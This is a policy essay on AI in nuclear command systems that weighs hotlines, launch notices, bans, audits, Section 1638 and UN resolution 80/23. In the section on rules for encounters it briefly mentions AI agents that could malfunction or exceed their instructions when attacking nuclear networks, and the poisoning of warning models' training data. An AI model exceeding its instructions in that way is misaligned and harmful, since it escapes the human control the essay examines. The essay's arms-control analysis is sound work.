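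A Chinese specialist did contribute to Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026. It pairs proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, with others by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both have taken part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The dialogue helps to inform official talks, but neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when they came out. Xi Jinping's visit to the White House that month covered AI among other topics, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

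### Declarations and definitions

In an October 2025 study for SIPRI, Su and colleagues propose that every nuclear-armed state publish its strategy for using AI in nuclear weapons systems and commit itself to using it safely. Such a declaration would be of little value unless it went further than the existing pledges of human control. It could list the functions for which the military uses trained models and those for which it prohibits them, which would give foreign diplomats something specific to ask about.

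A declaration would tell outsiders a government's policy, but not whether the government follows it, and a false one would be easy to write. As with treaty declarations, adding detail would make lying riskier, but mostly for the United States, because its contractors advertise their work, which could contradict a false claim. A US declaration would therefore be more believable than the same text from Russia, and American officials might resent an arrangement in which only their own lies were likely to be exposed.

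Su and colleagues suggest that a declaration endorsed by the UN Security Council could strengthen these commitments. It would make them more prominent but would not provide evidence that states were keeping them. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states are also the council's permanent members, so each could veto a later resolution accusing it of violating its commitment.

Jiang wants the United States and China to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues that cooperative agreements have to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. For each step from the satellites to the launch crews, negotiators could write down whether a human must be in the loop, on the loop or neither.

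This would be slow work even among people who share a language. In the American exercise, AI researchers used "explainability" to mean technical methods for making a model's output understandable, while policymakers often meant that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its conclusion. Wehsener and colleagues fear that such a misunderstanding could surface during a nuclear crisis.

A shared definition would settle whether a system like Herbert Lin's fully automated warning chain breaks the promise, which no inspector could decide today. It would not show what either side has installed, and a government could sign it without changing its systems.

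### Hotlines for AI incidents

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and a 2013 U.S.-Russian agreement added a link for cyber incidents. Su and colleagues propose similar bilateral links for military operations that involve AI. Jiang is concerned that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious network activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Over a hotline, the first government could quickly explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

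To run such a link, each side would need an office staffed day and night and authorized to send a message before the country's leaders have worked out what happened. Each government would also have to know whom to contact in the other. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while the United States divides the subject among the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon.

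A hotline call reveals only what the caller chooses to disclose. A government that ordered an attack can also use the hotline to blame a malfunctioning AI. Saying that the incident is "still under investigation" is especially convenient because nobody can disprove it for days. The receiving state would do better to ask for details it can check, such as which computers the program is using, and to see whether the activity stops when the caller promises it will.

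Some experts doubt that China would answer a hotline call. AsiaOne cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who notes that Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says no Chinese official wants to communicate with the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. If she is right, a new line for AI incidents would fail for the same reason as the old one. Routine messages might work better, because leaders could approve the wording in advance and let a duty officer fill in the time and place.

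The distance between states also affects how useful a hotline can be. Su and colleagues consider an AI hotline particularly relevant to India and Pakistan, but their account of the May 2025 conflict gives reason for doubt. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, one of which struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. No one could place a call and get an answer in that time, though a hotline might have helped in the hours before or after the strike.

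### A false alarm, with and without a warning

Governments can also notify each other of certain activities in advance. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any test of a long-range ballistic missile, including the launch and impact areas. Similar notices could cover research rocket launches or large exercises with autonomous vehicles.

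The following incident is invented but resembles a real one. American and Norwegian scientists launch a research rocket from the coast of northern Norway. In a Russian warning center, a trained model combines the satellite and radar data. In its first minutes, the rocket flies like a submarine-launched missile, and the model classifies it as one with 92% confidence. A real missile could arrive in about ten minutes.

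Without a notice or a hotline, the officers have little evidence to contradict the model's label. They can't find out why the model chose it, and the radar correctly shows that something is climbing. They report a possible attack, and their commanders raise the readiness of some missile units. If American intelligence notices Russian forces preparing for war for no apparent reason, the Americans may raise their own readiness. Russian software could then count the American move as further evidence of an attack. The alarm ends when radar shows the rocket heading out to sea, if the leaders have waited that long.

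When a state gives notice of a launch, staff at the warning center enter the launch site, direction and dates into a computer beforehand. The model still classifies the rocket as a missile, because the notice does not change its weights, but other software compares the rocket's track with the list of expected launches and flags a match. Officers then check whether the rocket stays on the announced path. An attacker could announce a research rocket and fire a missile instead, but radar would soon show it heading somewhere else.

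If the two countries have only a hotline, a Russian officer has to ask the Americans about a launch at a particular place and time. The American on duty may never have heard of the rocket and have to find someone who has. If the answer includes the expected landing point and arrives within five minutes, the Russians can check it against their radar, but an answer that takes 15 minutes comes too late to matter.

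A different cause changes the results. Suppose the model has mistaken sunlight on clouds for an engine, and there is no rocket at all.

| Cause of the alarm | Neither measure | Advance notice | Hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research rocket | Officers wait for radar to show where it is going | The track matches the notice almost at once | The Americans can explain the launch, if they identify it in time |
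| Sunlight on clouds | Officers rely on radar, which shows nothing | No help, since nobody planned a launch | The Americans deny a launch, as an attacker also would |

If sunlight triggers a false alarm in Russia's early-warning system, the hotline is still useful, but mostly for reassuring the United States. Russia can tell the United States that a sensor may be faulty and that Russian forces have raised their readiness as a precaution.

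In January 1995, Russian radar crews reported a possible missile that was actually a Norwegian research rocket, and aides activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia and other governments about the launch in advance, but the notice was lost somewhere between the foreign ministry and the radar station. Neither AI nor secrecy caused the alarm. A state that wants such notices to work has to test whether they reach its radar crews as carefully as it tests its sensors.

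Wehsener and colleagues also list joint data centers, which would help when a satellite mistakes sunlight for a missile launch. American and Russian officers would look at warning data from both countries together, so the Russians could see that American satellites had detected nothing. The Americans could tamper with the feed, but faking a stream of sensor data takes much more preparation than denying a launch. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1998 to share warning data and later planned a joint center in Moscow, but it never opened.

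### Sharing ways to make AI safer

In the tabletop exercise, players worried that a rival in a hurry would skip safety tests. Sharing good test methods could reduce that danger, and it would also benefit the country that shared them. For example, a more reliable Russian warning system would make an accidental attack on the United States less likely. Su and colleagues see a precedent in earlier cooperation on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right codes.

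Governments might agree to test every new warning model against a list of past failures before it goes into service. The list could include sunlight reflecting off high clouds, a training tape running on a live system and a faulty chip generating random numbers. Each country would build its own tests and run them in private.

Nobody outside the government would know whether a model had passed its tests. The government could easily lie about the results, but it would endanger itself by skipping the tests. This self-interest is a better safeguard than most declarations have, although it weakens if a military believes that fielding a system quickly matters more than getting it right. Participants in the American study suggested zero-knowledge reviews, which use cryptography to prove that a program has some property without revealing the program. Like a hash, such a proof would not show which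 file the warning center was running.

Sharing test methods also carries a risk, because a rival that learns how the United States tests its models may use those methods to build better military AI. The technical experts in the study thought that states could publish common standards without revealing sensitive methods. That seems plausible for a rule such as "test every model on faulty sensor data", but less plausible for the data themselves, which would show what a country's satellites can see.

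Su and colleagues also mention a commitment that large technology companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which some people describe as a promise of a kill switch for AI systems that pose intolerable risks. The researchers think a similar shutdown mechanism could serve as a fail-safe in nuclear systems. It would suit a drone better than a warning model, because officers who switched off a warning model in a crisis would lose the information it was providing, and a hacker who found the switch could cut off that information too.

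### A ban on autonomous nuclear weapons

Su and colleagues recommend an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as a concrete and achievable early goal. They believe no state operates such a system yet, so a ban would mostly prevent future deployments. An article in War on the Rocks urges the United States to seek agreements with other nuclear powers on the risks of putting nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) argues more generally for acting before militaries have adopted a technology and have something to lose.

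It may already be too late to prevent Russia from building Poseidon, which Wehsener and colleagues describe as an autonomous, nuclear-powered underwater drone that submarines would carry. They noted in 2023 that Russia claimed to be producing it, and they group it with other new Russian weapons meant to guarantee retaliation despite American missile defenses. President Trump has since announced a large expansion of those defenses called Golden Dome. Russia therefore has more reason to keep Poseidon than it did in 2023, and would probably want something in return for giving it up.

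The ban would also need a careful definition to avoid covering ordinary ballistic missiles, which fly by themselves once a crew has launched them. People fix a missile's target before launch, whereas an underwater drone might spend days at sea, choosing its own route and perhaps its own target. A treaty would have to state which of those choices a machine may make.

Poseidon can reportedly carry a conventional warhead as well, so Russia could call it a conventional weapon to avoid the ban. Su and colleagues therefore suggest that the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry nuclear weapons. But this could include many weapons that countries use in conventional wars. Su and colleagues report that India's BrahMos missiles have AI-based guidance and target recognition, and Pakistan evidently thought that one might carry a nuclear warhead. India would be very unlikely to give up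 that guidance for a treaty about underwater drones.

A simpler rule would forbid nuclear warheads on any uncrewed vehicle that can travel for hours or days, whether or not AI steers it. Satellites can photograph large vehicles at a pier, and inspectors with radiation detectors could check them for warheads, but outsiders could not follow the vehicles out to sea. A state could also cheat by keeping the drones unarmed and storing warheads nearby, but it would need loading equipment, guards and trained crews, which are all harder to hide than a change in software. Of the proposals, this ban is closest to the arms control that governments already know how to verify, though inspectors would learn nothing about the computers that warn of an attack.

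### Rules for encounters

In 1972, after many dangerous naval encounters, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. Captains had to keep clear of the other side's ships and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at them. Officers from the two navies met regularly to review complaints. In 1989 the two governments added an agreement on dangerous military activities, such as accidental border crossings, harmful use of lasers and interference with command and control networks.

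Su and colleagues propose rules for military systems that use AI, particularly near submarines that carry nuclear missiles. The rules would build on a voluntary 2014 code for unplanned encounters at sea, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined. An agreement might set a minimum distance between underwater drones and foreign submarines, or require a drone to turn away on receiving a certain signal.

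Such rules are useful because the other side can observe whether they are followed. A crew that sees a drone come too close can complain without knowing whether software or a distant operator was steering it. A state could hardly fake compliance, at least when the other side can detect its drones.

The same approach would not restrain AI whose use other states cannot observe. In December 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States announced plans to test algorithms that process sonar data to help crews track Chinese submarines. A Chinese captain would notice a ship that followed too closely, but not that its crew had used an algorithm to find the submarine. If the algorithm worked well enough, the ship could threaten China's ability to retaliate without following closely.

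Sisson and Jiang would extend the rules to computer networks. Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's NC3, and Jiang wants to prohibit AI from attacking such systems autonomously. An AI agent could malfunction or exceed its instructions, so both proposals address a real danger. But a country that discovers an intruder in its warning network can't tell whether a person ordered the attack. The attacker could claim that a person did or say that the AI acted on its own, whichever suited it.

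The 1989 agreement seems a better model because its rule on command networks applies regardless of who or what interferes. A plain promise to stay out of each other's nuclear networks would cover human hackers, AI agents and attempts to poison a warning model's training data, which Wehsener and colleagues also want states to forbid. The victim would still have to work out who was responsible. Wehsener and colleagues suggest an international body of technical investigators for this, which could help settle a dispute afterwards but would be too slow during a crisis.

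States would also have to decide which networks are off limits to cyberattack. The Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems, and Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that a cyberattack on the conventional part could then look like a threat to the nuclear arsenal. Publishing a list of protected networks would prevent some accidents, but it would also show a hostile government which networks to attack.

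### The objections

| Measure | What it discloses | What it leaves unproved | Cost of faking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National declaration | Policy on AI | Whether the military follows it | Very low |
| Shared definition of human control | What both sides count as a breach | Whether anyone is in breach | Very low |
| AI incident hotline | Whatever the caller chooses | Whether the explanation is true | Low, unless the caller gives details that the other side can check |
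| Launch notice | Time, place and direction | What the rocket carries | High, because radar can compare the flight with the notice |
| Shared safety tests | Test methods | Whether any system passed | Low, but the cheat endangers itself |
| Ban on uncrewed nuclear vehicles | Vehicles in port, if inspectors can visit | Whether the owner has warheads ready for them | Moderate |
| Rules for encounters | Behavior of ships, aircraft and drones | Whether AI was in control | High at sea, low in computer networks |

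None of these measures would reveal to an outsider how often a warning model is wrong. Critics can also argue that some would do harm.

Disclosure could help attackers. This is a strong argument against sharing test data or maps of protected networks, but a weak one against hotlines and launch notices, which reveal almost nothing about how a warning system works. Governments also have some control over timing. For example, a military could announce a software change after completing it, to avoid revealing in advance when its computers would be vulnerable.

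The risk of false reassurance is harder to answer. A former senior American official told researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology that "stability comes from confidence, uncertainty decreases stability," but this is true only if the confidence is justified. If a government falsely declared that humans make every launch decision, a rival that believed it might take a risk in a crisis, such as flying bombers close to the border, because it expected a person to hesitate. Military planners are trained to distrust such promises, so they may be less likely to be misled than legislators and the public, who might conclude that diplomats have solved the problem. The risk is smallest with measures the other side can check, such as launch notices.

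Unequal capabilities are another obstacle. Su and colleagues point out that states have adopted military AI to very different degrees, so they lack a common technical starting point. A state may not want to admit that its warning systems are weak, or to teach its rivals if they are strong. China argues that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, so it may suspect that common standards are a way to hold it back. These differences matter less for measures that require the same of every state. Pakistan can announce a missile test as easily as the United States can, whatever software either uses.

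The final objection, that AI may change too quickly for any agreement to keep up, is overstated according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. The paper argues that agreements need to keep pace with how fast militaries can absorb AI, which is slow enough that an agreement made now would remain relevant for years. The involvement of private companies could even make agreements easier, because their standards and testing practices are already partly public, and a treaty could refer to them without exposing a secret program.

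The reply is convincing for launch equipment, which militaries replace rarely and with great caution, but less so for the planning and intelligence software around it. The company behind a commercial language model like the one in Maven can replace it with a new version within months. An agreement that named particular models or tests would soon be out of date for such software, while a duty to announce missile launches would still apply after the software changed.

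## National reviews, laws and audits

A government can examine its own warning software without a rival's cooperation. It can send in reviewers who already hold security clearances, fix the problems they find and publish whatever seems safe to release. The United States has reviewed its nuclear forces this way several times, and the public findings from some of those reviews include bad management and poor morale. The public findings include very little about AI.

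### The fail-safe review

"Fail-safe" measures are safeguards against the accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) uses the term broadly enough to cover a bomb that a thief cannot set off, a way to destroy a missile launched by mistake, or a limit on the president's sole authority to order a strike.

Congress ordered a fail-safe review in the annual defense authorization act for 2022. The Pentagon announced the review in October 2022, in the same Nuclear Posture Review that included a promise to keep a human in the loop. The Nuclear Threat Initiative had campaigned for the idea since 2020. According to its fact sheet, *The Fail-Safe Review*, an independent committee would examine the safety, security and reliability of the weapons, NC3 and the attack-warning network. It would look for ways to prevent mistaken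 use, including a launch based on a false warning.

People with that mandate could have found out whether the warning network contains trained models, what those models can affect and how often they are wrong. Outsiders don't know whether they tried. Neither the announcement nor the passage Andreasen quotes from the law mentions AI.

The law required the Pentagon to model the review on one that Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led in the early 1990s. Her committee came up with more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorized or mistaken use, and its final report is now public. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports only that the new review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. The "final report" listed on that page is the one by Kirkpatrick's committee.

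The Pentagon has been more open about other reviews. In 2014, after missile launch officers had cheated on their exams, a retired general and a retired admiral led an independent review of the nuclear forces. They finished in June, and the report came out in November (MacDonald, 2014, *Independent Review of DOD's Nuclear Enterprise*). Cheating and low morale are embarrassing, but an enemy can do little with that information. An enemy could exploit a weakness in a warning sensor, which may be why the fail-safe review has stayed out of public view.

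Such a review can benefit other countries even if it stays secret. If the committee persuaded the Pentagon to fix a sensor that mistakes sunlight for missiles, Russians would be safer even if they never heard about it. Andreasen recommends reviews in every nuclear-armed state partly because they need no treaty or verification. NTI has held workshops on them with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan.

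In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams calls for a new round of fail-safe reviews that covers AI. She thinks some assumptions behind the older reviews may no longer hold, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. If she is right, a review committee might find a warning model that nobody can test well enough, and would have to decide whether to recommend removing it.

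### What Congress put into law

In December 2024 Congress passed the defense act for 2025, the *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 1638 makes it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards. The policy covers the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders and, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. This presumably means that a person must act before the process can continue, so it would not be enough for someone to watch and be ready to stop it.

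The section covers carrying out the president's decision but not what the president sees beforehand. Herbert Lin's warning chain, with no people between the satellites and the leader, would comply as long as human crews carried out the order. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, supports this reading in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, writing that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. Congress therefore adopted only half of the 2022 promise, which also covered informing the decision.

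The section has little legal force. Its title begins "Sense of Congress", which usually marks a nonbinding opinion. The statement of policy inside it is firmer, but Congress wrote "should" and attached no penalty, reporting duty or limit on spending. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* therefore overstates the section's effect when it cites it as an example of laws and agreements that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions. The section also does not seem to have led to detailed rules. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists as saying in September 2025 that the Pentagon had "no standing guidance, as far as we can tell" on whether and how to use AI in NC3.

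An earlier bill would have gone further. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which Senator Edward Markey and several members of the House introduced in April 2023, would have barred federal spending on an autonomous weapons system that could launch a nuclear weapon, or select targets for one, without meaningful human control. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The word "meaningful" was as open to argument in the bill as it is in the international pledges, but auditors can check compliance with a spending ban more easily than they can judge whether someone has compromised a principle.

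The defense act for 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, contains a section on the *Appropriate Scoping of Artificial Intelligence Research Within the National Nuclear Security Administration*. That agency maintains the warheads, so the section has little to do with warning or launch orders. *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a Congress that wants to speed up nuclear modernization but does not trust the Pentagon or the Department of Energy to manage it. Congress might well agree to more audits, though its main worry seems to be late deliveries.

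### Deciding which uses need the most scrutiny

Lin considers agreements on AI unverifiable, so he wants each state to limit its own risks. His *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. The table shows how they apply to a program that predicts which missile parts will soon fail and to one that judges whether an attack is under way.

| Lin's condition | Predictive maintenance | Attack assessment |
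|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Usually, such as a wasted part | No, a mistake could help to start a nuclear war |
| Companies do something similar | Yes, for aircraft and factory machines | Only in part, such as recognizing objects in images |
| People have time to review the output | Days or weeks | Minutes |
| Someone can check the output against the facts | Mostly, by testing the parts that crews remove | In part: radar can confirm a missile, but not its warhead or the enemy's intent |
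| The system still works without the AI | Yes, crews can replace parts on a fixed schedule | Only if officers can still read the sensor data themselves |
| Safeguards can limit the damage | Yes, through inspections and spares | Before a launch, yes; afterwards nobody can call a missile back |

Maintenance is the safer place to start using AI, but whether it meets the first condition depends on how many missiles one model covers. If a single model decides when to replace a part in all 400 of a country's missiles, one mistake could leave a weak part in every missile.

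Lin accepts that nobody can convert the six conditions into a common unit, so he suggests looking at how many a use meets. A simple count could make a well-designed attack-assessment program look acceptable. The program might run separately from the main system, have a second sensor as a check and resemble commercial image recognition, but still be the most dangerous model at the site. The first condition should probably come before the others. Lin also warns against judging AI apart from the forces it serves. A false alarm matters most to a state with missiles in silos, which it may feel it must launch before they are destroyed. Removing those missiles would reduce the danger whatever software the warning center used.

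For the dangerous cases, a 2025 memo published by the Federation of American Scientists proposes a standard risk assessment with three kinds of test:

- how often a model invents false information, using realistic and possibly secret data;
- how people work with it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure;
- how the model and its operators cope with simulated attacks, such as tampered inputs.

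The second test could measure how often officers accept a false attack report, a rate that the promise of a human in the loop does not specify. Testers could present a false report to officers near the end of a night shift and record how many accepted it. By the 3/n rule, about 300 trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that officers accept fewer than 1 in 100 such reports. A military could run that many trials in a year, whereas ruling out a very rare software error would take millions. However, the officers would know they were being tested and might be more alert than usual.

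Under the proposal, STRATCOM would help write the assessment and then apply it with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. That office and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the group of senior officials who approve requirements for the arsenal, which would bring AI specialists into decisions that nuclear specialists now dominate. The proposal's weak point is that STRATCOM would still be judging systems it wants to use. The memo also does not call for the results to be published.

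### The call for reports and independent audits

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wants military officials in nuclear-armed states to report regularly on how they use AI tools in nuclear operations and what they do to limit the risks. Independent auditors would check whether they follow best practices. In a speech to Nobel laureates that July, Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, had called "changeable national policies and executive orders" inadequate. He asked for legislation and for states to report to a standing group of government experts from several countries. He also wanted states to keep AI out of nuclear target selection and physically disconnect warning algorithms from launch authority.

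American commanders already report to Congress, but in very general terms. In a written statement to a House committee in March 2026, quoted by the Arms Control Association, Admiral Correll said that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help to interpret vast streams of data. Five months earlier, he had left AI out of his answers to the Senate on NC3. Even in the March statement, he did not say which streams he meant or whether any carry missile warnings.

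Kimball's proposal would have auditors examine "nuclear operations", and the scope of the audits would depend heavily on how broadly they interpret that term. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, delivered at an Arms Control Association event in September, Shanahan (2026) said the most serious risks may come from AI changing what commanders believe to be true, speeding up their decisions and increasingly acting on their behalf, rather than from giving it authority over the weapons. He also said advanced models bring a risk of "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious than automation bias.

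An auditor could check every approved part of the official warning network, correctly report that it contains no trained models, and still miss a model that influences the president's decision. For example, an intelligence officer elsewhere may have spent months reading a model's summaries of Chinese military exercises and now accept their account of China without question. When an ambiguous warning arrives, he might advise the president that an attack was to be expected. To find that model, auditors would have to trace the president's information back through conventional intelligence units, which would take far more people and meet far more resistance.

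Shanahan also said that developments in the year since his earlier article had only made the risks worse. An audit every few years could easily describe software the military had already replaced.

### Who could do the auditing

Several American institutions have the necessary access. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has followed the Pentagon's response to the 2014 reviews and to a separate 2015 report on NC3 (GAO, 2018). The DoD Inspector General has examined how the Pentagon governs its nuclear forces. It marked each recommendation with its classification, so outsiders could read the unclassified ones in a copy released under the Freedom of Information Act. Temporary panels can work too. The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management (2008) told the defense secretary that it had received full cooperation from across the department.

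These bodies know how to check whether an organization has done what it promised, but testing a neural network is a different skill. Williams observes that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. An audit team would need both kinds of expertise, and its AI specialists could not come from a company that sold the software.

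Congress could receive the results through an existing channel. A section of the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Posture* chapter requires designated officials to assess the safety, security and reliability of the nuclear command and control system in every even-numbered year. Congress could require these assessments to list the trained models in the system and the date someone outside the program last tested each one. Legislators with clearances would then know whether the system contained AI and have some evidence of how well it worked.

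A public version could give the number of models in the warning network, their general purpose, whether an officer reviews their output and how many of the auditors' recommendations the military has not yet carried out. It would have to leave out error rates, sensor data and anything drawn from the war plans. It might also leave out the maintenance models. These are harmless in themselves, but a list of failing parts would show an enemy which missiles are least likely to work.

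### Why a rival might believe an American audit

A Chinese official reading such a report would see Americans vouching for the American military. Criticism is more persuasive than a favorable finding, which would be easy to fake, because a government has little reason to invent embarrassing facts about itself. A later GAO report found that the Pentagon was making progress on the earlier recommendations but had not developed an approach to monitor long-standing problems. A foreign reader can reasonably conclude from such findings that the auditors are not just repeating what the Pentagon tells them.

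American audits are also more credible because the auditors work for Congress, where the president's opponents may hold a majority. But foreign governments cannot see the classified versions, and the Pentagon would press hardest to keep AI failures out of the public ones. American officials would have even less reason to trust a Russian or Chinese audit, because they would doubt that the auditors could criticize the military at all.

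Britain offers a rival less evidence. Its promise of human political control is a policy rather than a law, and Lord Coaker's answer to Lord West in the House of Lords covered only who can authorize nuclear use. A rival has some reason to believe that answer, because a British minister who knowingly misleads Parliament is expected to resign. An auditor with access could have told Parliament whether the warning data that reach the prime minister pass through a trained model.

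### A law as a costly signal

In the study of conflict, a costly signal is a step that would be more damaging to a state if it were bluffing. The automated threats that Schwartz and Horowitz described in War on the Rocks would work by committing a leader to carry out the threat. A law against automated launch would instead commit a leader not to automate it. A president who wanted an automated launch system would have to hide it from legislators, lawyers and auditors, and would need help from many people who knew it was illegal.

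A clear national ban can matter even without foreign inspections, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 50 people have to know about a secret automated launcher, and that each has an independent 0.5% chance per year of reporting it to a congressional committee. The chance of at least one report in a given year is about 22%. If a clear ban raised each person's chance to 2%, the total would rise to 64%. If only five people knew, as might be the case for a small model in a planning office, the total under a ban would be about 10%. A rival therefore has more reason to trust a law against automated launch than one against AI in planning.

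Section 1638 is a weak signal by this standard. An officer who saw a troubling program could not cite a clear offense, and a president gave up very little by signing it. A spending ban like Markey's and a yearly certification to Congress by a named official would together make cheating riskier.

Congress can also repeal any law it passes, and the annual defense act gives it a chance to do so every year. But repeal requires votes in both houses, and foreign embassies read American laws, so a rival would know that the restriction was gone and might have months to ask why. An administration can change a policy much more quietly, as the Trump administration did in 2026 when it left "all actions critical to" out of the American promise.

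The harder case is a president who leaves the law in place but secretly reinterprets it. He could decide in peacetime that a computer should launch nuclear weapons under certain conditions, and have officers switch it on in a crisis. His lawyers could then argue that the computer was executing a decision by the president and that switching it on was the positive human action. Soviet leaders could have defended an automatic version of Perimeter the same way.

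## The 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems

An American law restrains only the United States. In 2025 Mexico took AI in nuclear command to the UN General Assembly, where each of the nine nuclear-armed states has one vote and none has a veto. On December 1 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command. None of the nine voted for the resolution, although it asks for far less than an inspection.

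### What the Assembly asked for

The text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has a long preamble and four operative paragraphs, which set out what the Assembly wants to happen:

1. The Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies that affirm human control, put it into practice, and rule out AI systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also urges them to tell "relevant forums" voluntarily about these measures and how they carry them out.
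3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states would develop in existing disarmament bodies.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, in 2026.

Only the second paragraph calls for information from states. None of the four paragraphs provides for inspections, sets a deadline or names an office to collect replies. The reports are voluntary and "without prejudice to national security", so a government could withhold anything it considered secret and still comply. The resolution mentions verification only in the preamble, which suggests that AI might help verify nuclear disarmament. Despite the word "demands", the resolution is not legally binding, as RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out.

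A cooperative government could still reveal a good deal under the second paragraph. The United States, for example, might explain which steps between a warning and a launch require a person, who approves a new model for the attack-warning network, and who tests it. These explanations would not expose sensor data or war plans. But a reluctant government could respond by republishing its existing pledge.

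The first paragraph covers all NC3 systems, with or without AI, so it would apply to a fully automatic version of Perimeter that used only fixed rules. The ban on systems that start decisions by themselves covers only those that use AI. Neither paragraph clearly rules out Herbert Lin's chain, in which models produce the warning and the recommendation and a leader approves the strike. Because the Assembly did not define "control" or "oversight", a government could argue that the leader made the decision and that its officers oversee the models.

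The resolution also leaves unclear which states should publish a policy. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon States" means only the five recognized powers. The resolution uses the same term without defining it, so Israel, for example, could treat the request as addressed only to those five.

### The sponsors' case

Mexico submitted the draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, and ten more countries later joined as sponsors. All 16 are non-nuclear states. Their preamble warns that AI could shorten the time for decisions and distort the information behind them, and that flawed outputs could lead to the accidental or unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.

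Mexico presented the draft as a modest step. Its delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the text would cost nothing and create no new mechanism or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made record. Mexico had consulted other countries since July and changed the draft in response. It argued that the Assembly had to start dealing with the subject because inaction could lead to catastrophe.

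The sponsors' case also rests partly on secrecy. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, explains that non-nuclear states worry about how hard it is to verify the extent of AI in nuclear systems, so they have proposed confidence-building measures that address the technology itself. Under Resolution 80/23, published policies would give other countries something to compare with budgets, contracts and the accounts of former officials, but the resolution would not solve the verification problem.

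### How the nine voted

The First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft on October 31, 2025, by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations roll call shows that six of the eight opponents were nuclear-armed states and the other two were Argentina and Burundi. The full Assembly adopted the text by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the Central African Republic as the additional opponent. None of the nuclear-armed states changed its vote.

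The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs. It approved a preamble paragraph about AI's technical weaknesses, such as malfunctions, intrusions and bias, by 94 votes to 8 with 47 abstentions. It approved the fourth operative paragraph, which put the subject on the 2026 agenda, by 101 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions.

| State | Whole text | AI's weaknesses | 2026 agenda | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
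| United States | Against | Against | Against | Too little on AI's benefits |
| United Kingdom | Against | Against | Against | Same joint statement |
| France | Against | Against | Against | Same joint statement |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Premature, with key terms undefined |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against | No explanation listed |
| North Korea | Against | Abstained | Abstained | No explanation listed |
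| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Reportedly similar to the other recognized nuclear powers' |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | A complex subject that needs more discussion |
| Pakistan | Abstained | In favor | Abstained | Omits other nuclear risks of AI and differences between states |

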